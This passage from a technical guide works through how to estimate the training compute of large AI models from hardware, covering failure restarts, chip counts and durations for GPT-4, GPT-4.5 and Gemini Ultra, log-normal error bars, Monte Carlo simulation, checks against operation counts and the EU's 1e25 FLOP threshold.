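This formula leaves out restart time. Erben and Erdil separately estimate that reloading a checkpoint takes roughly 5 minutes. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, so reloading after each one would add 35 hours, or 2.7 percent of the 54 days. Meta claims only that useful training took up more than 90 percent of the time. If the true share was just above 90 percent, utilization over the whole run was about 37 percent, so the loss could be as much as 4 percentage points.

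Other developers have reported similar or smaller losses on clusters of up to about 32,000 GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports effective training time of up to 97 percent for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues report 95 to 97 percent for a Meta job on about 32,000. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes an earlier run that lost 56 percent of its time to failures.

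Failures may matter much more at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster this size would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, partly because GPUs take longer to connect to one another as their number grows. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44 percent. Meta's system of separate groups cuts the delay to 3 minutes and raises the share to 80 percent. These percentages are calculated using restart times from a test on 98,000 GPUs, not recorded during a long run.

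The share of time left for training depends heavily on the failure rate. Erben and Erdil's rate gives a failure every 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which at eight GPUs per server would be one every 50 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. With 10-minute restarts, training would get 67 percent of the time at Erben and Erdil's rate and 80 percent at the Meta job's rate.

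*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates even larger clusters. When all the chips train in lockstep, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful steps falls to 40 percent at 2.4 million chips. Splitting the chips into four or more groups that train more independently keeps that share at about 99 percent. Meta estimates a loss of useful time similar to the lockstep result for a cluster 24 times smaller, so the assumptions about failures and restarts matter at least as much as the number of chips.

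The estimate for a run on 100,000 chips or more therefore depends on how the developer recovered from failures. A steady MFU of 35 percent becomes 15 percent over the whole run with Meta's slow restarts and 28 percent with its faster ones. The higher figure is the better guess, because a company paying for so many GPUs has a strong reason to avoid slow restarts, and Salpekar and colleagues call the 44 percent of time spent training with them "unacceptable".

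### GPT-4

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's chip count or training duration. Erben and colleagues repeat a report of about 25,000 A100s, which they credit to Patel and Wong, who wrote about GPT-4's design in 2023 for SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Lee's figure of 90 to 100 days comes from Epoch AI's database.

Taking 95 days and the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s, the most these chips could have done is

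25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 312e12 = 6.4e25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1e25 FLOP, which implies a utilization of 33 percent. Epoch AI calculated this estimate from hardware and training duration, so it can't confirm the utilization. SemiAnalysis describes GPT-4 as sparse, and the 20 percent utilization suggested earlier for mixture-of-experts models would give 1.3e25 FLOP.

The range of 90 to 100 days makes the training duration uncertain by a factor of only 1.05. The chip count has no published range, and rounding alone would make it uncertain by about a factor of 1.1. But the reported figure of 25,000 might be wrong, or it might describe the installed cluster instead of the chips allocated to the run. An uncertainty factor of 1.3, or 19,000 to 33,000 chips, seems reasonable, though this is a judgment.

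### GPT-4.5

Epoch AI needed to know how much OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.5, and it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP. It therefore estimated the number of chips and days directly:

| Input | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Geometric mean | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100) | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 | 1.6 |
| Duration (days) | 90 | 165 | 122 | 1.35 |

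The GPT-4.5 chip count is based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third-party estimate. The images can help show how much hardware the site could hold, but not how many of its chips were used for GPT-4.5. These ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so each has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value.

At the geometric means of the chip count and duration ranges, H100s running at their 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s would perform 6.6e26 FLOP. The 25 percent default for a language model of unknown design reduces this to 1.6e26, about 2.6 times the 6.4e25 that Epoch AI's list of large models gives for GPT-4.5. Epoch inferred its figure from the model's benchmark scores. Even the low ends of both ranges, 40,000 chips for 90 days, give 7.7e25 at 25 percent utilization.

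To get 6.4e25 from the geometric means, utilization would have to be about 10 percent. That is possible for a very large and unfamiliar run, especially if failures were frequent. The developer may also have used part of the cluster for other work, or the test scores may understate the compute. The available evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the uncertainty seems wider than the ranges for chips and days imply.

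### Frontier models from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 1e25 FLOP ends around the middle of 2025. For many of its 2025 entries, Epoch AI used neither a chip count nor a training duration.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6e26 | Training time, available hardware and xAI's statements |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | Test scores |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2e25 | Operation count, preliminary |
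| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4e25 | Anthropic's comments on the training cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | Comparison with earlier models |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0e25 | Comparison with earlier models |
| GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 | None | Performance and the developer's resources |

Of these models, Epoch AI has estimated chip count and training duration only for Grok-3 and GPT-4.5. Outsiders don't know either number for the Claude models, GPT-4.1, o3, the two Gemini models or the video generator Veo 3. However, Epoch AI's older estimate of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training compute combined hardware details with test scores.

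To make a hardware-based estimate for one of these models, an outsider has to start from the developer's total chip count and guess what share the run used. If that share could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, it adds uncertainty of a factor of 3.2 in either direction, before counting the uncertainty in the total, the duration or the utilization. GPT-4.5's share of roughly a sixth is near the geometric middle of that range, but it is only one example, and if Epoch AI is right about GPT-5, the share can fall sharply from one model to the next.

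## How the uncertainties combine into an error bar

A guess about the share of a developer's chips that one run used can put an estimate off by a factor of 3 on its own. Errors in duration, peak performance and utilization add further uncertainty. Multiplying the error factors together would make the error bar too wide, because the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

### Adding errors in logarithms

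The four inputs of the formula multiply, so their logarithms add:

ln C = ln N + ln L + ln H + ln U

A factor-of-2 error in any input changes ln C by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one input tells us nothing about the errors in the others, the variance of ln C is the sum of the variances of the logarithms of the four inputs.

Most of the inputs roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. A 90% range then reaches 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle on the log scale. That constant is the same for every input and cancels, so an estimator can work directly with 90% factors:

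k = exp(√((ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …))

Here k₁, k₂ and so on are the factors for the separate inputs, and k is the factor for the whole estimate.

Suppose an outsider knows the chip and its number format, the chip count within a factor of 1.5 and the duration within a factor of 2. For utilization the outsider uses 30 to 50 percent, Epoch AI's typical range for large runs. The middle of that range on a log scale is √(0.3 × 0.5), or 39 percent, and both ends are within a factor of 1.29 of it. The combined factor is

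exp(√(0.405² + 0.693² + 0.255²)) = exp(0.843) = 2.3

If all three errors were in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 1.5 × 2 × 1.29 = 3.9. The chance of an error that large in either direction is a little under 1 percent, so an error bar of 3.9 would be closer to a 99% interval than a 90% one.

For a commercial model with few published details, the ranges are much wider. Suppose the chip count is known within a factor of 5, the duration within a factor of 3 and the peak within a factor of 2, while utilization has the same range as in the previous case. The combined factor is then about 8. The table gives each input's share of the log-variance (the variance of ln C) in both cases.

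| Input | Cluster roughly known: factor | Share of log-variance | Cluster mostly guessed: factor | Share of log-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 | 23% | 5 | 60% |
| Duration | 2 | 68% | 3 | 28% |
| Peak performance | 1 | 0% | 2 | 11% |
| Utilization | 1.29 | 9% | 1.29 | 1.5% |
| Combined | 2.3 | | 8.0 | |
| All errors in the same direction | 3.9 | | 39 | |

Because the logarithms are squared, the largest uncertainty dominates. For the outsider with the roughly known cluster, learning the exact utilization would shrink the error bar only from a factor of 2.3 to 2.2, while learning the exact duration would shrink it to 1.6. For the mostly guessed cluster, knowing the exact utilization would shrink it from 8.0 to 7.9, and knowing the exact chip count would shrink it to 3.8. When a hardware-based estimate is uncertain by an order of magnitude, the cause is nearly always the chip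 count or the duration.

### When utilization dominates

Utilization's small shares of the log-variance depend on the 30 to 50 percent range, which is too narrow for many runs. The range suggested earlier for a language model of unknown design was 10 to 50 percent, a factor of 2.2 either side of 22 percent. With that range, the error bar for the roughly known cluster is a factor of 3.1, and utilization accounts for half of the log-variance.

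For GPT-4, the ranges given earlier are a factor of 1.3 for chip count, 1.05 for duration and, if the model is a mixture of experts, 2 for utilization. They combine to a factor of 2.1, and utilization accounts for 87 percent of the log-variance. The earlier estimate of 1.3e25 FLOP therefore has a 90% interval from 6e24 to 2.7e25, which includes Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25.

If a developer publishes its GPU-hours, utilization is almost the only quantity left to estimate, so an estimator should focus on it. Otherwise, the estimator should focus on chip count and training duration.

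Estimators need to check that all ranges cover the same probability before combining them. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5, for example, cover 80%. Multiplying ln k by 1.28 converts a log-normal 80% range to a 90% range, which raises the factor for GPT-4.5's chips from 1.6 to 1.8 and the factor for its duration from 1.35 to 1.5.

Assuming utilization of 10 to 50 percent, the GPT-4.5 estimate is 1.5e26 FLOP within a factor of 2.9, or 5e25 to 4.3e26. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4e25 FLOP, inferred from test scores, falls inside this interval, at about the 10th percentile.

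### Monte Carlo estimation

The formula for combining factors works only for independent, log-normal inputs that multiply. Estimators who need something more flexible use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the inputs many times and records the results. The procedure for training compute has six steps:

1. Write down a 90% range for each uncertain input, with low end a and high end b.
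2. Choose a distribution for each. For a log-normal, the median is √(a × b) and the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(b/a) / 3.29.
3. Draw one random value for each input.
4. Multiply the values to get one possible training compute.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 10,000 times.
6. Sort the results. The middle one is the median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval.

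Suppose a run used about 20,000 H100s for about 90 days, with the uncertainties of the roughly known cluster. One draw might give 22,600 chips, 59 days and 41 percent utilization, which comes to 4.7e25 FLOP at the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s. Over many draws, the median is about 6.0e25 FLOP and the interval runs from about 2.6e25 to 1.4e26. With 10,000 draws, the ends of the interval move by only about 1 percent from one simulation to the next, so the quality of the input ranges matters far more than the number of draws.

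Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, used this method to put error bars on training costs. They gave each input a range based on the available data. For example, they had three values for the ratio of a server's price to the price of its GPUs, ranging from 1.54 to 1.69, and chose a wider 90% range of 1.3 to 2.1. They then divided the simulated costs by the median, so the interval showed relative uncertainty and could apply to any model in the dataset.

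In the simulation, the hardware and energy cost of GPU-trained models ranged from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the chip's price, which is accurate within a factor of 2, and the chip-hours, which are accurate within a factor of 3. Combining only those two in the log formula gives a factor of 3.7, which is close to the simulated range.

A more recent simulation also agrees with the formula. Epoch AI estimated how many H100s Anthropic's cloud spending could rent at the end of 2024. The inputs were annual spending, with a 90% range of $2.73 billion to $4.47 billion, and an effective price of $1.51 to $2.52 per H100-hour. The simulation gave a median of 209,000 H100s and an interval of 145,000 to 298,000, a factor of about 1.43 either side of the median. The log formula gives the same factor. For simple products, an estimator can calculate the error bar by hand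 and use simulation for harder cases.

### Choosing a distribution

Log-normal distributions suit quantities that can't be negative and are known to within some factor. Their median is lower than the midpoint of the range. For example, Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. The midpoint of that range is 2.6, but the log-normal median is 2.2.

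The choice of distribution is less clear for utilization, because utilization can't exceed 1. Cottier and colleagues sampled it from a normal distribution. For a range of 30 to 50 percent, this makes little difference, since the normal distribution centres on 40 percent and the log-normal on 39. For a range of 10 to 50 percent, they centre on 30 and 22 percent, so the choice changes the estimate by a third. With this wider range, the normal distribution would also produce a negative utilization about once in 150 draws, while the log-normal would produce a value above 100 percent about once in 900. The log-normal is the better choice for a wide range, with a cap at some realistic maximum.

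Some uncertainties are about which of two interpretations is correct. For example, OpenAI disclosed its computing capacity in gigawatts without making clear whether it meant the power of the computing equipment or of the whole site. Epoch AI's simulation used a mixture of the two interpretations. In 90 percent of draws, it treated the figure as equipment power, with only a small adjustment. In the other 10 percent, it treated the figure as site power and divided it by a factor between 1.1 and 1.7 to remove cooling and other overheads.

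An unreported number format should also be treated as a set of discrete cases. An H100 has one peak throughput for BF16 and another for FP8, so a smooth distribution between them would put most of the probability on values the chip doesn't have.

Rounding error can also have its own distribution. OpenAI seems to have rounded its capacity to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so Epoch AI added an error of up to 50 megawatts in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones. Because this error is added to the capacity instead of multiplying it, it is easy to simulate but awkward to include in the log formula.

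### Median and mean

The median of a log-normal distribution is lower than its mean, because a few very high values pull the mean up. The ratio is

mean / median = exp(σ² / 2)

where σ is the standard deviation of ln C, or ln k / 1.645. For the roughly known cluster, with k = 2.3, the mean is 14 percent above the median. For the mostly guessed cluster, with k = 8, the mean is 2.2 times the median.

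For a single model, the median is the better number to report, because the true value is equally likely to be above or below it and "within a factor of k" describes a range centred on it. For totals, the mean is the right number. If ten models each have a median of 1e25 FLOP and an error bar of a factor of 8, their expected total is 2.2e26 FLOP, more than twice the sum of the medians. Adding up the median estimates for a company's models, to see what fraction of its computing budget went into training them, therefore tends to give a total that is too low. Epoch AI avoided this when it studied OpenAI's spending in 2024, by giving most of the models a range of FLOP instead of a single estimate and simulating the total.

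### Correlated inputs

Independence often fails, most commonly for chip count and duration. If the correlation between their logarithms is ρ, the formula gains a term:

(ln k)² = (ln k_N)² + (ln k_L)² + 2ρ × ln k_N × ln k_L + (ln k_H)² + (ln k_U)²

A fixed rental budget makes ρ negative. A developer can spend the same money on many chips for a short time or on fewer chips for longer, so an outsider who has guessed too many chips has probably guessed too few days. In the roughly known cluster, ρ = −0.5 reduces the error bar from 2.3 to 1.9, while ρ = 0.5 widens it to 2.7. A positive ρ can occur when the chip count and training time come from one source who exaggerates, or when an outsider guesses both from a general impression of the project's size.

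To simulate a correlation ρ between chip count and duration, the estimator draws two independent standard normal values, z₁ and z₂, and uses z₁ for the chip count and ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²)z₂ for the duration. Epoch AI similarly gave Anthropic's cloud spending in 2024 and 2025 a correlation of 0.5, presumably because any reporting error would affect both years.

When the budget is well known, it is simpler to estimate chip-time by dividing the budget by the rental price than by multiplying chips by days. Suppose an outsider knows a run's rental cost within a factor of 1.2 and the price per chip-hour within a factor of 1.29, the uncertainties Epoch AI gave for Anthropic's 2024 spending and prices. The chip-time is then known within a factor of 1.4. If utilization is between 30 and 50 percent, the training compute is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, and utilization accounts for 40 percent of the log-variance.

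Budgets for single runs are usually much vaguer than this. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI turned that into a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, a factor of 3 either side of the geometric mean.

A budget for buying hardware, by contrast, limits the number of chips but not how long they run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest future training runs from the money spent on the cluster, the FLOP/s that a dollar buys and the length of the run. An outsider who knows only the purchase cost has no reason to assume that a bigger cluster ran for fewer days.

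Chip-hours taken from someone else's dataset may have been calculated from training compute. Cottier and colleagues could estimate chip-hours more often and more reliably than the number of chips and the training time separately, partly because they could divide a model's training compute by the speed its chips achieved. Using such chip-hours to estimate training compute would be circular and would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

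Peak and utilization are correlated, because the same achieved speed is a smaller share of the FP8 peak than of the BF16 peak. If an outsider who doesn't know the format samples the two separately, some draws will combine the FP8 peak with a utilization that makes sense only for BF16, adding spread that isn't real. It is better to choose the utilization range after the format in each draw, or to sample the achieved speed per chip directly.

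### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google has not published the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models. Epoch AI estimates it at 5.0e25 FLOP by combining a hardware-based estimate with evidence from test scores. The calculation is in a public notebook.

According to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google trained Ultra on its TPU v4 chips, in groups of 4,096 called SuperPods, and connected SuperPods in several data centres. The report does not give the number of SuperPods or the length of the run. The notebook takes its chip counts from two secondhand sources. SemiAnalysis suggested that Google could have used two sets of seven SuperPods, or 57,344 chips. The news site The Information reported that Google had gathered 77,000 chips for the Gemini effort, but that number may include chips used for the smaller Gemini models.

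The TPU v4 has a peak of 275 TFLOP/s in BF16 and no faster floating-point format, so the peak is not in doubt. The notebook uses a utilization of 40 to 60 percent. Its text gives a duration of three to six months, and its hardware-based estimate is about 6e25 FLOP.

A critic on an internet forum objected that the notebook's code uses one to six months, not the three to six in its text, and that 40 to 60 percent utilization seems too high.

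The arithmetic supports the objection about duration. The middles of the ranges on a log scale are 66,400 chips and 49 percent utilization, which gives 2.35e25 FLOP per month:

66,400 × 275e12 × 0.49 × 2.63e6 s = 2.35e25 FLOP

The geometric midpoint of one to six months is 2.4 months, which gives 5.8e25, close to the notebook's 6e25. The midpoint of three to six months is 4.2 months, which gives 1.0e26. The published number therefore matches the range in the code rather than the one in the text. This doesn't establish which range Epoch AI intended, though three to six months looks more plausible for a model of this size than a range starting at one month. Both typical ranges given by Erben and colleagues start at two months.

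The objection about utilization is harder to settle. Google's published rates in Epoch AI's 2022 list run from 39 to 62 percent, so 40 to 60 percent fairly describes what Google's engineers had reported. But published rates tend to be high, and they leave out interruptions. Google reports that goodput, the share of time spent on useful training steps, rose from 85 to 97 percent on its largest training job, so interruptions alone would lower 40 to 60 percent to between 34 and 58. Sending data between data centres probably slowed the chips further. A range of 30 to 50 percent seems more reasonable, and it lowers the central estimate by a fifth.

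The table shows how the hardware-based estimate changes with the two ranges. It treats every range as a 90% range, including the range of 57,344 to 77,000 chips.

| Duration | Utilization | Estimate (FLOP) | 90% factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 months | 40–60% | 5.8e25 | 2.5 |
| 1–6 months | 30–50% | 4.6e25 | 2.6 |
| 3–6 months | 40–60% | 1.0e26 | 1.5 |
| 3–6 months | 30–50% | 7.9e25 | 1.6 |

Accepting both objections gives 7.9e25 FLOP, close to the critic's preferred 8e25. The corrections partly cancel, because the longer duration raises the estimate by 73 percent and the lower utilization reduces it by 21 percent. If the duration could be anywhere from one to six months, it accounts for over 90 percent of the log-variance, so the mismatch between the text and the code matters much more than the argument about utilization. The error bars for a duration of three to six months are probably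 too narrow, because two secondhand chip counts are weak evidence for a range.

Epoch AI combined the hardware-based estimate of Gemini Ultra's training compute with one based on the model's test scores. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. These score-based estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the errors are log-normal, about 90% of the estimates fall within a factor of 5 of the true value.

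A common way to merge two independent estimates is to average their logarithms, weighting each by 1/(ln k)², where k is its error factor, so that estimates with wider error bars count for less. Epoch AI's list of large models gives no weights for Gemini Ultra, but the hardware-based estimate is 6e25 and the merged estimate is 5.0e25. Equal weights would therefore imply a test-score estimate of about 4.2e25. Weights based on the error bars would give the hardware-based estimate three times the weight of the other, which implies a test-score estimate of about 3e25.

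If three to six months is the right duration, the merged estimate also has to rise. With a hardware estimate of 1.0e26, equal weights would give 6.5e25 and weights based on the error bars about 9e25. Epoch AI's 5.0e25 is therefore probably too low, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 if its utilization range was right and by less if that range was too high.

The test-score estimate may also be too low. For its work on leading 2024 models, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, which came out after Gemini Ultra. Developers learn to get better scores from the same compute, so an older model needed more compute to reach its scores than those curves imply. If Epoch AI used the same curves for Gemini Ultra, it underestimated the model's compute.

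Sometimes it is better to use one estimate and keep another as a check than to merge them. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2024 at 384,000 H100s based on power and 506,000 based on cloud spending. It used the power-based estimate and checked it against the spending-based one, because OpenAI had disclosed its power capacity directly and the spending estimate needed more assumptions.

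### Errors that many estimates share

Averaging over many models reduces independent errors but not errors that all the estimates share. If 100 estimates are each within a factor of 2 and their errors are independent, their geometric mean is within a factor of 1.07 of the true geometric mean.

A default utilization can introduce an error shared by every estimate that uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumed 40 percent for all the largest training runs to work out how fast a supercomputer each run needed. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) often assumed 30 percent when it could not derive a model's utilization, citing Epoch AI's guide, although the guide's default for such models is 40 percent. If 40 percent is right, all the estimates that used 30 percent are a quarter too low, and adding more models to the dataset would not reveal the error.

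Suppose an analyst averages 50 runs, each with the uncertainties of the roughly known cluster, and applies one default to all of them. Errors in chips and duration are separate for each run, so their variance in the average is one fiftieth of what it was. If the default is wrong by the same factor for every run, the average is within

exp(√((0.405² + 0.693²)/50 + 0.255²)) = 1.32

Utilization accounts for 9 percent of the log-variance for one run, but 83 percent for the average of 50 runs if its error is the same in all of them. In practice, part of the error differs from run to run, so utilization's share for the average is below 83 percent. A simulation can include both parts by drawing one shift in utilization that applies to every run and a separate, smaller shift for each.

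*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) gives an expected accuracy of within a factor of about two for most of its compute estimates, based on comparisons between estimation methods. This range applies to individual models and does not show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. The comparisons can test the default utilization assumption only for models with enough published detail for an operation count.

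A constant proportional bias does not affect estimated growth rates. If every estimate is 30 percent too high, the ratio between any two of them is still correct. Growth estimates become biased when true utilization changes and the default does not. If utilization rose from 25 to 45 percent over six years while estimators kept using one number, the true growth factor over the period would be 1.8 times the estimated one. Since 1.8^(1/6) is about 1.10, the true annual growth factor would be about 10 percent higher than estimated.

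That 10 percent is small compared with the growth itself. Epoch AI extrapolates that training compute grows 4.6 times a year, and correcting for the 10 percent would raise this to 5.1 and shorten the doubling time from 5.4 months to 5.1.

A constant utilization default could also overstate growth in training compute. Measured utilization on language models has not risen steadily. It was 32 to 39 percent for Narayanan's models in 2021 and 21 percent for Beam in 2026. Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning both tend to lower utilization. If utilization had fallen from 30 to 15 percent over six years, a constant default would overstate growth by about 12 percent a year.

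These figures assume that every estimate in the trend is hardware-based. Operation counts don't use a default, so including them reduces the bias. If half the models at every date have operation counts, the 10 percent falls to about 5. But the mixture can change over time, because many of the largest developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to count operations. If a dataset had only operation counts at the start of a six-year period and only hardware-based estimates at the end, with a default 1.5 times too high, it would overstate growth by 7 percent a year even if true utilization never changed.

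Cottier and colleagues ran into a similar problem with costs. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so they had to estimate the chips' cost by one method and use it for every model trained on them. Training costs grew 2.4 times a year with all the models included and about 2.9 times a year without the TPU models. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between Google and other developers. But the 90% interval for the full dataset, 2.0 to 2.9, comes from how the models scatter around the trend, so it would not widen if all the TPU costs were wrong in the same direction.

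## How published error bars are graded, tested and used in law

An error shared by all the estimates does not show up in the scatter of the data, so readers of a compute database have to rely on the error bar beside each entry. Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three confidence labels, each standing for a 90% interval.

| Label | 90% interval | Range for an estimate of 1e25 FLOP | Typical case |
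|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3.3e24 to 3e25 | The developer reported the total, or only utilization is missing |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 1e24 to 1e26 | The number format is missing too, as with MedBERT |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.2e23 to 3.1e26 | Chips and duration come from secondhand reports, as with GPT-4 |

The labels are coarse. The range from bottom to top is ninefold for a Confident estimate and nearly a thousandfold for a Speculative one.

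Epoch AI chooses a label based on which details it had to assume and how far off each assumption could be. If it assumed only the utilization, the estimate stays Confident, because Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 percent typical for language models and that range adds a factor of only 1.29. The same label can therefore apply to a total that the developer published and to one that rests on a default utilization.

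Each label also covers training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and Epoch AI bases it on the least certain of the three. A model whose training compute is well known can be labeled Likely because its dataset size is poorly known, so the label may overstate the uncertainty in the compute.

When utilization is unreported, assuming a default value can make a compute estimate far too high but is unlikely to make it far too low. If the estimate assumes 39 percent, the middle of the 30 to 50 percent range, it is unlikely to be more than about 1.4 times too low, because the highest recent figure for a full training run is 56 percent. If actual utilization was 14 percent, as in Beam's whole run, the estimate would be 2.8 times too high, just inside the Confident range. At 5 percent, for reinforcement learning, it would be nearly 8 times too high. Likely is therefore a safer label for a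 run that consisted largely of reinforcement learning, or for a recommendation model, even when utilization is the only thing missing.

OpenAI set a similar target in 2018. It aimed for estimates within a factor of 2 to 3 of the true value for AI results since 2012, and within an order of magnitude for older ones, but didn't say how often it expected to meet that target. If it meant that two estimates in three would be within a factor of 2, the matching 90% interval is a factor of about 3, the same as for Epoch AI's "Confident" rating.

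### Tests against operation counts

When a developer publishes the architecture, the training data and the hardware, an estimator can calculate training compute both from the operation count and from the hardware. The estimator can then test the default utilization directly by comparing it with the utilization implied by the operation count.

OpenAI published the inputs for several such pairs. The table recalculates four of them.

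| Run | Operation count (FLOP) | Maximum at peak speed (FLOP) | Implied utilization | Utilization OpenAI assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image classifier) | 4.9e17 | 1.5e18 | 32% | 33% |
| VGG (image classifier) | 8.5e18 | 2.6e19 | 32% | 33% |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1.9e21 | 8.1e21 | 24% | 33% |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech recogniser) | 2.5e19 | 4.1e19 | 61% | 50% |

Using OpenAI's own rounded totals would change these percentages by about one point. A fifth pair, for the translation model Seq2Seq, cannot serve as a test because the printed operation count does not follow from its inputs.

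The 33 percent default was almost exactly right for the two image classifiers. The inputs to VGG's hardware-based estimate multiply to 8.7e18 FLOP, within 2 or 3 percent of the operation count. OpenAI's post gives the estimate as 1e19, which makes the gap look larger.

The 33 percent default did worse on the other two. In Neural Architecture Search, software designed and trained 12,800 networks, and the hardware-based estimate was 40 percent higher than the operation count. Part of that gap may come from the operation count, which assumes the same amount of arithmetic per image for every network. For Deep Speech 2, the default would have given a little over half the operation count.

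The geometric mean of the four implied utilizations is 35 percent, so the 2018 default was about right on average. The spread around that mean corresponds to a 90% interval of roughly a factor of 2. Four runs are too few to estimate the factor precisely, but it is consistent with OpenAI's warning that the GPU-time method can easily be off by that much.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise for its 2022 guide. For the few models with enough published detail, the two methods differed by at most a factor of 1.7. The guide recommends doing both calculations wherever possible as a check.

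Erben and colleagues made the largest comparison, plotting both estimates for 23 models from Epoch AI's database. They report a difference of 1.4 times, plus or minus 0.68 (presumably the standard deviation), but don't say whether 1.4 is the typical gap in either direction or the average ratio of one method to the other. If it is the typical gap, the methods may still agree on average, whereas an average ratio of 1.4 would mean that one method gives systematically higher results, a bias that a larger sample would not remove.

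On the second reading, if the ratios are log-normal, their median would be about 1.26 and 90 percent of them would lie between 0.6 and 2.7, still within a factor of 3. Erben and colleagues also report an R² of 0.897, a measure of how closely the two sets of estimates move together. R² depends on how widely the models differ in size as well as on the errors, so it can't be converted into an error bar without the underlying data.

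Operation counts also have errors, but much smaller ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8e25 FLOP from the simple formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token and 4.06e25 FLOP from a detailed calculation that includes attention over long texts, a gap of 6 or 7 percent.

Two recent language models, Beam and DeepSeek-V3, extend the test to larger clusters. The earlier estimates, which used a default utilization of 30 percent, were 2.3 times the operation count for Beam and 0.77 times for DeepSeek-V3, so both would qualify as Confident.

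### What the tests show about undisclosed models

All of these comparisons are only possible for models whose developers published nearly everything, including chip-time. The tests therefore leave out errors in chip count and training duration, which are the main uncertainties for most commercial models.

Adding uncertainty about chip count and training duration to a test error of a factor of 2 gives a more realistic error bar. If an outsider knows the chip count within a factor of 1.5 and the duration within a factor of 2, the combined error bar is a factor of 2.9, just within the Confident grade. If the outsider knows them only within factors of 5 and 3, the error bar is a factor of about 8, and the grade is Likely.

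Erben and colleagues chose 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details, which may have included measured utilization. If a developer did disclose it, the comparison for that model tests the formula but not the default utilization. The runs that OpenAI checked do test a default, but they are all from the 2010s, and none involved the long reinforcement-learning stages that now take up much of a developer's chip-time.

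For several of the best-known models whose training compute is undisclosed, Epoch AI estimates it from test scores instead of hardware. To measure the method's error, Epoch left out models with known compute, one or several at a time, and estimated their compute from the rest. These estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error |
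|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 times too high |

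Five of the seven estimates are within a factor of 3 of the known compute, so an estimate based only on scores should be labeled Likely, not Confident. Five are too high, and the geometric mean of the ratio of estimated to known compute is 1.4. The method put two of the five models with known compute below 1e25 FLOP above that threshold. Both mistakes would matter to anyone using the scores to decide whether a European rule applies.

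Outside checks on compute estimates for undisclosed models are rare. One comes from Inflection AI, which reported training Inflection-2 with 1.0e25 FLOP and said that the next version used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that the next version used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 because it scores higher. On that assumption, GPT-4 took at least 2.5e25 FLOP, about 20 percent more than Epoch AI's hardware-based estimate of 2.1e25. This agreement is only weak support for the estimate, since Inflection AI may itself have relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute, and a model can score higher without more compute.

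### The European Union's 30 percent margin

Crossing the European Union's 1e25 FLOP threshold brings duties such as safety evaluations and incident reports for a model's provider, the company that places it on the European market. The accuracy of a compute estimate therefore has legal consequences. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

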